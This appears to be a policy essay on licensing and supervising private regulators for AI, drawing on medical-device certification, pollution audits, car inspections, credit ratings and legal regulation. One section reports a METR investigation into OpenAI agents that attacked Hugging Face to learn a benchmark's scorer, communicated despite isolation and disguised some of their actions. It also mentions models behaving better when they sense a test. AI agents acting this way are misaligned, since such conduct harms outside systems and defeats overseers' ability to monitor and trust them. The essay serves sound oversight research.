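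In March 2023 the EU extended the old certificates to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided that manufacturers applied for new ones in time. Some high-risk implants can therefore stay on sale under the old rules until nearly eighteen years after French inspectors entered PIP's factory. These certificates are probably more reliable than PIP's, since notified bodies issued most of them after joint assessments had begun. But the extension also favored manufacturers that had waited over those that had paid early for new certificates.

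Stricter licensing probably removed some weak bodies, but it also created a shortage. Nearly as many bodies eventually qualified as there were in 2018, which suggests that the timetable was a bigger problem than the entry requirements. The EU made every notified body requalify, then sent nearly every device that needed a certificate to the few that had finished. It could have waited for more bodies to qualify before setting expiry dates for the old certificates, or started with the most dangerous devices.

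In December 2025 the Commission proposed another revision, this time to reduce the burden. It would end the fixed five-year life of certificates and let notified bodies replace some factory visits with remote audits. Remote audits would save time, but they would also make it easier to deceive assessors, which PIP managed to do even when they visited its factory.

AI will add to these bodies' work. The July 2026 amendment lets notified bodies for medical devices and other products assess the AI in those products if their existing designation covers the necessary independence and competence. They must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products begin. The amendment's preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months, so it would expire around the application deadline. A notified body that applied on the last day and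 waited fourteen months, as the first one did under the 2017 regulation, would get its AI designation in March 2029, almost eight months after the rules began. The amendment allows a single application for both designations, which is meant to shorten the wait. But Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that would grant the designations.

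## Why might a private regulator miss the target, and how can a state find out?

TÜV Rheinland answered both to the German authorities, which had designated it as a notified body, and to PIP, which paid its fees. Every private regulator is in a similar position, because it depends on the government for its licence and on clients for its income. Neither the government nor the client sees all of its work. The client knows how many days the assessors spent on site but not how carefully they read the files, and the government often sees only the finished report.

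Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own. Hidden knowledge is a relevant fact that only the agent has. A private regulator may know, for example, that its only biologist has resigned. Hidden effort is work that the principal can't observe. If a red-teaming company reports that it failed to make a model help with a toxin, officials can't tell from the result whether ten experts spent a month trying or two beginners spent an afternoon. Licence conditions can reduce hidden knowledge, but they do less about hidden effort because the work begins after the licence is granted.

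A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, and its staff may not notice the change. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, who study decision-making, argued in 1997 that even honest auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's affairs.

### What leniency pays

Suppose, with invented figures, that a private regulator can earn an extra $10 million by being lenient, because it spends less on testing and its clients renew their contracts. Losing its licence would cost it $60 million in future profits. If p is the probability that the government detects the leniency and revokes the licence, the expected loss is p × $60 million. Leniency is profitable if this loss is less than $10 million, which is true when p is below one in six.

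| Chance of detection and revocation | Expected loss | Net result of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | Gain of $4 million |
| 16.7% | $10 million | Zero |
| 20% | $12 million | Loss of $2 million |

Catching lenient regulators deters leniency only if the government then revokes their licences. A government that catches 20% of lenient regulators but revokes the licences of only half of those is back to punishing 10%, and leniency is profitable again. Officials will hesitate to revoke a licence when the largest AI developers have only two or three other regulators to turn to. They are more likely to impose a smaller punishment, such as a fine or a ban on taking new clients.

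The government can also make a licence more valuable, so that a regulator has more to lose. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that, for the same reason, better-paid officials are less corrupt if somebody supervises them. When Buenos Aires cracked down on corruption in hospital purchasing, higher wages reduced corruption only where the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

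This arithmetic leaves out professional pride and reputation, which keep many assessors honest without any supervision. It also leaves out financial desperation. A licence worth $60 million to a healthy firm may be worth almost nothing to a private regulator that expects to go bankrupt next year, because it has little future profit to lose.

### Why the government can't wait for disasters

Where harm is frequent, as with car crashes, a government can spot a lenient regulator from its results. Rare disasters happen too seldom for this to work quickly. Suppose the target allows a 1% chance each year of a disaster among one regulator's clients, leniency raises that chance to 3%, and the government revokes the licence after any disaster. Over five years, a lenient regulator has a 14% chance of losing its licence, and a careful one that meets the target has a 5% chance. Leniency therefore adds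 only nine percentage points to the risk. If the $10 million gain from leniency also covers five years, the added risk costs the regulator about $5.5 million on average, so leniency is still profitable.

The government would have to wait 98 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster among the lenient regulator's clients. By then, there would also be a 63% chance of at least one among a careful regulator's clients.

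Penalties also deter less the later they come. At an interest rate of 8%, a loss of $60 million in ten years is worth about $28 million today, which raises the break-even chance of detection from 17% to 36%. A government that wants to deter leniency about rare harms therefore has to inspect the regulator's work soon after it is done.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, shows how much such inspection can achieve when the government also changes who chooses and pays the assessor. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two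 years and could decertify an auditor for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They studied 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

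Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so factories could no longer choose their own. Auditors were paid from a central pool and earned 45,000 rupees (about $900) whatever they reported, which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and these repeat readings are called back-checks. In the second year, the researchers paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

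The old system had been producing false reports. Factories under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some of these factories without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of the factories were over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

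| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. This suggests that a paid auditor's bias can be corrected, although an auditor who visits three times a year is much less involved with a client than one who works inside an AI laboratory.

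The factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

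Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the board seldom took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than one in ten cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than seven in ten when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed the behaviour of the factories that had reason to fear the board. Under either set of rules, about three in ten factories submitted no audit.

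The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at once, so another change at that time could have contributed.

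The reforms also probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the back-checks. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid 24,000 rupees, they couldn't have afforded to take the samples. A government that adopts only one of these reforms shouldn't expect an 80% reduction in false reports.

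Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300. They warn that the gains might fade after two years if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### What carries over to AI

An AI assessor whose income depends on pleasing the developer faces the same temptation as a Gujarati auditor, and a fee too low to pay for serious testing would be an early warning in either market. An AI model is easier to back-check than a factory in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a back-checker can repeat the original test on it months later.

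A harder problem is that not everyone agrees on what to measure in AI, as they did in Gujarat. The back-checkers there used the same instruments as the auditors and compared the result with a fixed legal limit, so a large gap between the two readings usually meant that somebody had lied. An AI assessor can miss the target without lying. Suppose a private regulator asks a model 500 easy questions about toxins and truthfully reports that the model refused them all. A back-checker who repeats those questions will get the same result. The government has to ask different questions to discover that the original ones were too easy.

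An adequacy assessment is even harder to repeat because it relies largely on judgement. Paying two competent teams to match each other's verdicts would reward agreement rather than accuracy.

The size of the market matters too. In the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms worked in the first year. With only three or four firms able to assess a frontier model, a developer can deal with all of them regularly and offer jobs to their best staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should probably last longer than a year where an auditor must first spend time learning a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI assessment, but they would also give the assessor and the client more time to become friendly.

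### Six days inside OpenAI

A recent investigation shows the conditions under which outside AI assessors now work. In July 2026, OpenAI was running many AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skill. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, according to Fortune (2026). It later asked METR, one of the few experienced evaluators, to investigate with help from Redwood Research, another research group.

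METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked them to add. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

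METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed them to analyze about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents under investigation. They describe their AI assistants as often unreliable, and found errors in the assistants' work that had gone unnoticed for some time. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, and Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, both point out that METR depended on the company it was investigating.

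The credits came to about $67,000 for each day on site. A central pool like Gujarat's would therefore have to cover computing as well as salaries, or assessors would still depend on developers for computing. Even with that funding, assessors would depend on a developer if its own model were the best tool for reading its records. They could reduce this dependence by repeating part of the analysis with a competitor's model.

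METR also disclosed a subtler pressure on its staff, who knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR takes no fees, but it depends on future access much as a commercial auditor depends on future contracts. It deserves credit for disclosing this, and a government should assume that other assessors feel the same pressure without mentioning it.

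The investigation still exposed serious problems. OpenAI first provided about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much larger set. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 7% of the records contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised. OpenAI cooperated voluntarily and could have stopped after the first two days. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right of access, so they would have less need to keep a company's goodwill.

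Assessors also have to protect what they receive. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that an unnamed developer had supplied these credits free of charge too. METR found no evidence that the thieves had reached sensitive information. A private regulator with access to unreleased models would be a more tempting target, so a government has good reason to make security a licence condition.

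Few people are qualified to audit the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for professional outside auditing of AI companies, notes that many experts on these models own shares in the companies that build them. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors, while admitting them without safeguards would create conflicts of interest. Selling the shares before starting work would solve the simplest cases, but it wouldn't help with an expert who hopes to be hired by the same company next year.

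Policy experts also move between these fields. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California on how to check what AI companies tell it. Since contributing, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state's emergency services office, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool is from which developers, assessors and governments all recruit, though they don't show that the advice was biased.

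### The tools of a supervising state

If the government assigns each company its regulator, a regulator's verdict has less effect on whether it wins its next contract. Assignment also prevents regulator shopping, in which a company picks the regulator it expects to be most lenient. But the company then can't choose the regulator with the most expertise in its product. As a compromise, the government could let the company exclude one or two candidates, for example because they work for a competitor, and draw the regulator by lot from the rest.

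Rotation is a milder version, in which the company chooses its assessor but must change assessors every few years. In 2002 three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission urged Congress to require it for the auditors of public companies, but Congress declined. Gujarat's old rules already included a three-year limit, but false reports were still common. Rotation brings a fresh look at the company, but it does little if every available assessor competes for clients by being lenient.

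A few back-checks can be enough. Suppose 10% of a lenient regulator's reports are false and officials repeat a random sample. Two back-checks have a 19% chance of including at least one false report, which is enough to deter leniency in the $10 million example if revocation always follows. If repeating a false report exposes it only half the time, officials need four back-checks. These numbers are almost the same whether the regulator files 100 reports a year or 1,000. Officials must choose the reports themselves and keep the choice secret until the work is finished. They should also have a different team repeat the work, since a regulator that checks itself will tend to repeat its mistakes.

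A trial system with a known fault is the better tool for detecting weak tests. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version by the economist David Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. In AI, officials could ask a developer to submit a model with a planted weakness. The weakness could be harmless in itself. For example, the model could reveal a code word when a user approaches a forbidden subject indirectly.

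Five trials with planted faults can be enough to show that a regulator misses too many. A regulator that finds 90% of planted faults would miss three or more out of five less than 1% of the time, so one that misses three almost certainly isn't that good. Gathering the same evidence from real disasters could take decades. The trials are hard to keep secret because the developer has to take part, and assessors who suspect a trial will work harder than usual, just as some models behave better when they detect signs of a test. The trials also test only for the kinds of fault that officials thought to plant.

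Direct reporting addresses changes made between the finding and the final text. In METR's case, OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting errors. Many of those edits may have improved the report, but outsiders can't tell which. Delivering the report to the government and the developer at the same time, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make such edits harder. Officials could also ask for the raw test results and recalculate some of the figures.

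Incident reports give officials evidence that doesn't come from the private regulator. After each incident, they can ask whether the regulator had tested for that kind of failure and what it had concluded. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Developers can't be the only source of these reports, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, and a law could let victims like it report directly to the same office.

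To revoke a permanent licence, the government must show that the regulator failed. If the licence has to be renewed periodically, the government can instead make the regulator show that it succeeded. But Gujarat recertified its auditors every two years without catching the fabrication, because the board had no independent readings to compare with their reports. A regulator would find it much harder to pass on paperwork alone if renewal also drew on back-checks, planted faults and incidents. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would have its own reason to ask for the same records.

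### Why not let the government do the testing?

A government that can repeat assessments, build trial models and interpret raw results could presumably test AI models itself. This is a strong objection to using private assessors, because they add a layer between the government and the product that could fail. CDT lists proposals for a government body that would assess and approve AI systems before release, and for a single independent or semi-independent testing organisation.

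The usual reply is that sampling costs the government less than doing every assessment itself. Suppose private regulators carry out 200 assessments a year at $500,000 each. Doing all of them would cost the government $100 million, while repeating one in ten would cost $10 million. Total spending would be higher with sampling, because companies would still pay for the original 200, but the government would need far fewer scarce experts.

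The saving shrinks when there are few companies to supervise. With five developers and four assessments each, the full programme costs $10 million. At that rate, repeating two of the 20 assessments would cost $1 million, but the government needs a permanent team with the full range of skills, including biology and hacking. That team might cost $8 million a year whether it does two assessments or 20. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments would cover only the very largest developers, so the bill would use delegation where the cost argument for it is weakest. The argument is much stronger for thousands of companies that sell hiring software or medical devices.

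Other arguments for private regulators still apply in a small market. Private firms can pay more than the civil service, and several teams using different methods may find faults that a single government laboratory would miss. A government laboratory is also open to political pressure, because its ministers may want a national champion to succeed and its budget depends on politicians whom developers lobby.

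Governments could test for a few dangers themselves, especially where testing requires secret knowledge, and leave the rest to private regulators. The public laboratory that runs these tests could also carry out the back-checks, which would spread its fixed cost over more work and keep its staff in practice.

### What public testers can do now

Britain comes closest to having such a laboratory. AISI already tests leading American models before their release, but it relies on developers' consent. Its accident with Claude Mythos 5 in July showed that public testers also need someone to check their work.

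CAISI, its American counterpart, has testing agreements with several developers but a small budget. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave the security agencies a larger role. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability within 60 days. The agencies would use these benchmarks to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release.

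An earlier draft proposed 90 days. The president delayed signing it after industry objections, including some from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, according to PPC Land. The episode suggests that developers can pressure government testers as well as private ones.

The order's threshold identifies models with enough hacking ability to deserve a closer look, but it isn't a target because it doesn't specify how safe they must be. On paper, the government can't block a model's release, because the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). But officials have other powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on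 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The NSA could check a private regulator's verdict on hacking risk with secret benchmarks, since developers can't train their models on them. The agency could tell the regulator that it had missed something without revealing the questions. But a regulator that lost its licence on such evidence would find it hard to defend itself, and the public couldn't judge whether the government's test was any good.

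The administration has kept its framework for early access secret, as well as the questions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September. In mid-October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether a developer that took part could also share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI because it needs American developers to keep giving it access.

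## Does competition between private regulators raise or lower standards?

When companies choose their private regulator, each regulator has to attract clients. It can charge less, work faster, use better tests, build a reputation that impresses the companies' customers, or be lenient with its clients. A government wants regulators to compete in all of these ways except the last.

A lenient regulator can easily look like an efficient one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough assessment of an AI model takes twelve weeks and costs $2 million. One regulator automates half the work and offers the same assessment in six weeks for $1 million. Another skips half the tests and offers the same terms. The two bids look equally attractive to the developer, and the government later receives a passing report from each regulator. Unless someone can tell the two regulators apart, competition rewards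 skipping tests as well as automating them, and skipping them requires no investment.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep regulators from being lenient. They also expect rivals to watch one another, since a regulator that loses a client to a lenient competitor has a reason to expose it. To keep up the pressure to improve, they want companies to be able to switch regulators easily. Clark and Hadfield suggested making each regulator hand over a departing client's test sets and results. Campaigners for AI verification are more hopeful. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that companies with a trusted seal will gain a market advantage, so safety will pay for itself.

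The licensing argument holds only if the target is clear enough for two honest regulators to reach the same verdict. The government must also discover wrong verdicts quickly and be willing to act on them. If either condition fails, a company can pick a regulator that will pass it.

Regulator shopping can let unsafe models pass even if every regulator is honest. Suppose each regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can quietly try three regulators and use the best result has a 27% chance of getting an unsafe model passed. Or suppose each regulator has a 20% chance of being lenient. The chance of finding at least one lenient regulator is then 49% among three and 89% among ten. Adding competitors therefore makes regulator shopping easier unless the government removes the lenient ones.

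### Paying for vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to study what would make regulators invest in good tests. The model has 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators. Diligent regulators spend 1 unit of profit on better tools and staff and catch 60% of unsafe companies, while lax regulators spend nothing on these and catch none.

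The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. They see how diligent their regulator is before deciding whether to take safety precautions. In the paper's main example, a company that skips precautions moves one and a half times as fast as a safe company, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the regulator catches the unsafe company, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

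When two companies compete for a prize worth 100 units per period, each earns an average of 49 after paying for safety if both are safe. Under a lax regulator, a company that skips safety while its rival doesn't earns 60. If both skip it, they earn 30 each. Each company therefore earns more by skipping safety whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were safe. A diligent regulator cuts what a company earns by skipping safety while its rival is safe from 60 to 44, less than the 49 it earns by staying safe.

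Diligence works in this example, but somebody has to pay for it. The paper compares two kinds of government payment. A bounty rewards a regulator for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe client. The table shows a regulator's profit under each type of payment, when the payment is 1.2 units.

| What the companies do | Bounty, diligent regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, diligent regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
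|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act safely only under a diligent regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

When regulators are paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a diligent regulator's clients behave safely for fear of being caught, so it catches nobody and loses money. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because there would still be nobody to catch. In the simulations, regulators and companies tended to copy whoever was earning the most, so under bounties, regulators stopped being diligent and companies stayed unsafe.

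Under the vigilant incentive, many regulators became diligent and deterred unsafe behaviour. But once companies routinely acted safely, a lax regulator earned 1.2 and a diligent one only 0.2, so regulators grew complacent and unsafe behaviour could return.

The paper warns that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if regulators win work by becoming known for the faults they find. Red-teaming companies often build their reputations this way, but one that had made its clients much safer would have few faults to publish.

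The model assigns companies to regulators, so companies cannot shop around for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that companies free to choose would pay more for a regulator likely to judge them favourably. When companies act safely only under supervision, a diligent regulator earns just 0.2 units more than a lax one. A slightly larger premium for leniency would cancel that advantage, and it would be small compared with the prize of 100 units that the companies are racing for.

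The vigilant incentive also depends on the government finding every unsafe company that a regulator missed. If the government found only one in five, a lax regulator would keep its payment the other four times, so the payment would have to exceed 5 units, instead of 1, to make diligence worthwhile. Weak detection also makes deterrence expensive when the threat is losing a licence.

The paper also compares the market with a government regulator whose tests are equally good. The government regulator deters unsafe behaviour more reliably, but the paper still concludes that the market is better. Private regulators stop investing when diligence isn't profitable, which leaves companies free to take risks when society gains from the extra speed. This advantage depends on the assumption that a government regulator never relaxes, and on who is harmed. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the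 company that causes it, and in an illustration based on language models of the GPT-3 era, the market mainly produced too much regulation. When the paper added large harms to outsiders, equal to about a fifth of the social benefit of getting the technology early, the case for the market became much stronger.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a later model that adds users who decide whether to trust an AI system. In this model, regulators do good work if the government can recognise and reward it. They also do good work if users can see how effective each regulator is and base their trust on that, as long as regulation doesn't cost too much. This model doesn't include regulator shopping either, so the best evidence on shopping comes from real markets.

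### Car inspections in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for drivers' cars and licenses private garages to do them. Drivers choose the garage, and the state limits the fee. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages seemed to use leniency to break into the market.

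The target was very clear, since the state set the emission limits and a machine measured the exhaust. But an inspector could temporarily adjust the engine or test a cleaner car in place of the customer's, and the record would show an ordinary pass. The customer knew the garage had helped, but the state saw only the test result. Hadfield and Clark's argument therefore requires the government to set a firm target and also check some of the cars itself.

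The study didn't assign competitors to garages at random, so places with many garages may differ from places with few in other ways that affect pass rates. The limit on fees also gave garages more reason to offer leniency, since they couldn't attract customers by cutting prices. AI assessors would probably be free to set their own fees. But a driver who fails usually faces a repair bill, whereas an AI developer might lose months in a race against its rivals. Most developers would gladly pay a higher fee to avoid that delay.

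### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

An inaccurate credit rating is harder to recognise than a dirty exhaust, because even a safe borrower sometimes defaults. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. The law barred banks from buying low-rated bonds, so borrowers were buying what the law professor Frank Partnoy, whose work Clark and Hadfield draw on, calls a "regulatory license" to sell to banks. Such a borrower cares more about getting a high rating than an accurate one.

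Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, grew through mergers in the late 1990s and 2000. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, compares the two older agencies' ratings across industries, since Fitch gained more ground in some than in others. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. Their ratings there also matched less closely the interest rates that investors demanded, and became worse at predicting defaults.

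Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang challenged this result in 2015. They argued that features of an industry that Becker and Milbourn hadn't measured might affect both Fitch's share and the level of ratings. When they accounted for these features, the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared. Becker and Milbourn's study is therefore weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than the New York inspections.

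Competition can also bring stricter standards. A.M. Best was for many years the main agency rating American insurance companies. A 2012 study by Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that when S&P entered that market, it demanded more than Best did for a similar grade. The insurers that asked S&P for a second rating were mostly the stronger ones within each of Best's grades. They wanted to show customers that they were safer than other insurers with the same grade, which a lenient agency couldn't help them do.

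The effect of competition also seems to depend on who pays the rating agencies. In a 2014 study, Han Xia found that S&P's ratings of companies became more responsive to their credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. A rival that investors pay for accurate ratings puts different pressure on S&P than one paid by the borrowers it rates.

However, reputation didn't always depend on accuracy. Clark and Hadfield cite Ramin Baghai and Becker's study of ratings for bonds backed by commercial property loans. After errors forced S&P to withdraw ratings and damaged its reputation, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

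None of these agencies faced the licensing that Hadfield and Clark propose. In 2006 Congress even barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The record therefore shows how agencies compete when no government enforces a target. The result then depends heavily on whether the people who pay for ratings want them to be accurate.

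### Lawyers who could choose their regulator

Clark and Hadfield present legal services in England and Wales as a promising example of their design. Some law firms there can choose between the regulators that the Legal Services Board supervises. New kinds of legal business took about a third of the market within three to six years of the 2007 reform taking effect, and they tended to innovate more and satisfy more customers. But Clark and Hadfield concede that competition between the regulators themselves has been "very limited in practice". Each regulator grew out of a profession with its own title and training, so an individual solicitor can't easily switch to another regulator.

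Some regulators tried to attract firms. *The emerging market in authorisation* (Webb, 2016), a paper for the Board, quotes the chair of the barristers' regulator as saying that two practices led by solicitors had moved to it for better value and less red tape. The regulator for legal executives, another branch of the profession, published advice on its website for firms that wanted to switch. Firms that chose an unusual regulator often described it as cheaper or "lighter-touch". By mid-2016 the barristers' regulator oversaw nine firms run by solicitors.

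The Board's staff looked for signs of harm, and in January 2017 their paper *Identifying the benefits and risks associated with the changing shape of legal services regulation* (Peplow, Armstrong and Webb, 2017) reported little switching and no major concerns. The regulators did offer different levels of protection. Solicitors' firms, for example, needed insurance of at least £2 million per claim, while firms under the barristers' regulator needed £500,000. Barristers can't hold clients' money, so their clients faced less risk of losing it, and the lower requirement was not necessarily lenient.

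The clearest sign of regulator shopping came from firms that handled compensation claims. After the government banned referral fees for personal injury claims in 2013, up to 20 of these firms moved to the solicitors' regulator. The claims regulator believed they moved mainly because of referral fees. But the complaints service for legal clients knew of no firms that had switched regulators to escape investigation.

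Insurance was the main obstacle to switching. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees most law firms, treated a firm that moved to another regulator as if it had closed, so the firm had to buy six years of insurance against late claims. This typically cost about three times the firm's annual premium. Peplow and colleagues recommended that the Board only monitor switching. The Board then approved a rule change that removed the insurance requirement for firms moving to a regulator that had signed an agreement with the Authority, as Legal Futures' *LSB removes run-off obstacle to firms switching regulators* reported. The Board therefore made competition easier before it had much evidence of how competition would work.

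Few firms switched regulators. The first moves after the change came in October 2018, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British firms switch regulator* (2018). Two firms moved entirely to the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which regulates property lawyers, and three moved only their property work. According to data the council later gave the Law Society Gazette, eight firms had left the solicitors' regulator for the council in five years, or about one in 1,300 of the more than 10,300 firms it regulated. Another seven had moved their property work or set up a sister company under the council. The council said it had turned down some applicants.

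Individual lawyers moved faster when they disliked a proposed change. The Law Society Gazette reported that 112 legal executives joined the council in twelve months when it looked as if the solicitors' regulator might take over regulating their profession, compared with the usual ten or fewer a year. This shows that lawyers will choose between regulators when they have a strong reason and an easy route, but it doesn't show that the council is more lenient. The council is still seeking new firms in 2026, and its chief executive told Legal Futures in *“Come and join us”, CLC tells conveyancing and probate specialists* that its firms generally pay less for insurance.

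The serious failures happened under the solicitors' regulator, which faced little competition. Axiom Ince, a solicitors' firm, collapsed in 2023 after more than £60 million of clients' money went missing. SSB Law failed later, and PM Law Group followed in February 2026. The Board had called the regulator well run and proactive in 2023, according to the Law Society Gazette. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, blames a light-touch approach that the Board adopted in 2022. Its president complains in the New Law Journal's *Super-regulator's 'light touch' criticised* (2026) that the Board relied on what regulators reported about themselves.

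The Board has since become stricter. It set performance targets for the solicitors' regulator and publicly censured it after SSB's collapse, according to the Legal Services Board's *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers*. But an independent review, the Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), concluded in July that the Board "has lost its way". The review urged the existing regulators to work more closely together and the government to review the whole system by 2029. In August the Legal Services Consumer Panel (2026) called for one compensation scheme covering all clients. Legal Futures' *Consumer panel lays out case for single legal regulator* reports that the panel also wants to replace the eight current regulators with one.

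Hadfield and Clark are right that the English system lets private bodies regulate an industry under public supervision. But it gives little support to their claim that competition improves regulation, because so few firms have switched regulators, and it doesn't show a race to the bottom either. The system's failures are better evidence about supervision than about competition. The supervising board relied on regulators' own reports and missed serious problems at the largest one, so it would have been poorly placed to notice leniency if more firms had switched.

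### Five developers and three assessors

Assessors would face more pressure in AI than in any of these markets. The New York study covered about 2,500 tests per garage, so no single driver mattered much to a garage's income, yet leniency still spread. If five very large developers shared three AI assessors, each assessor would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one could cost it most of its income.

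Hadfield and Clark warn that the market may be too small to sustain competing regulators if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments would create a market that small.

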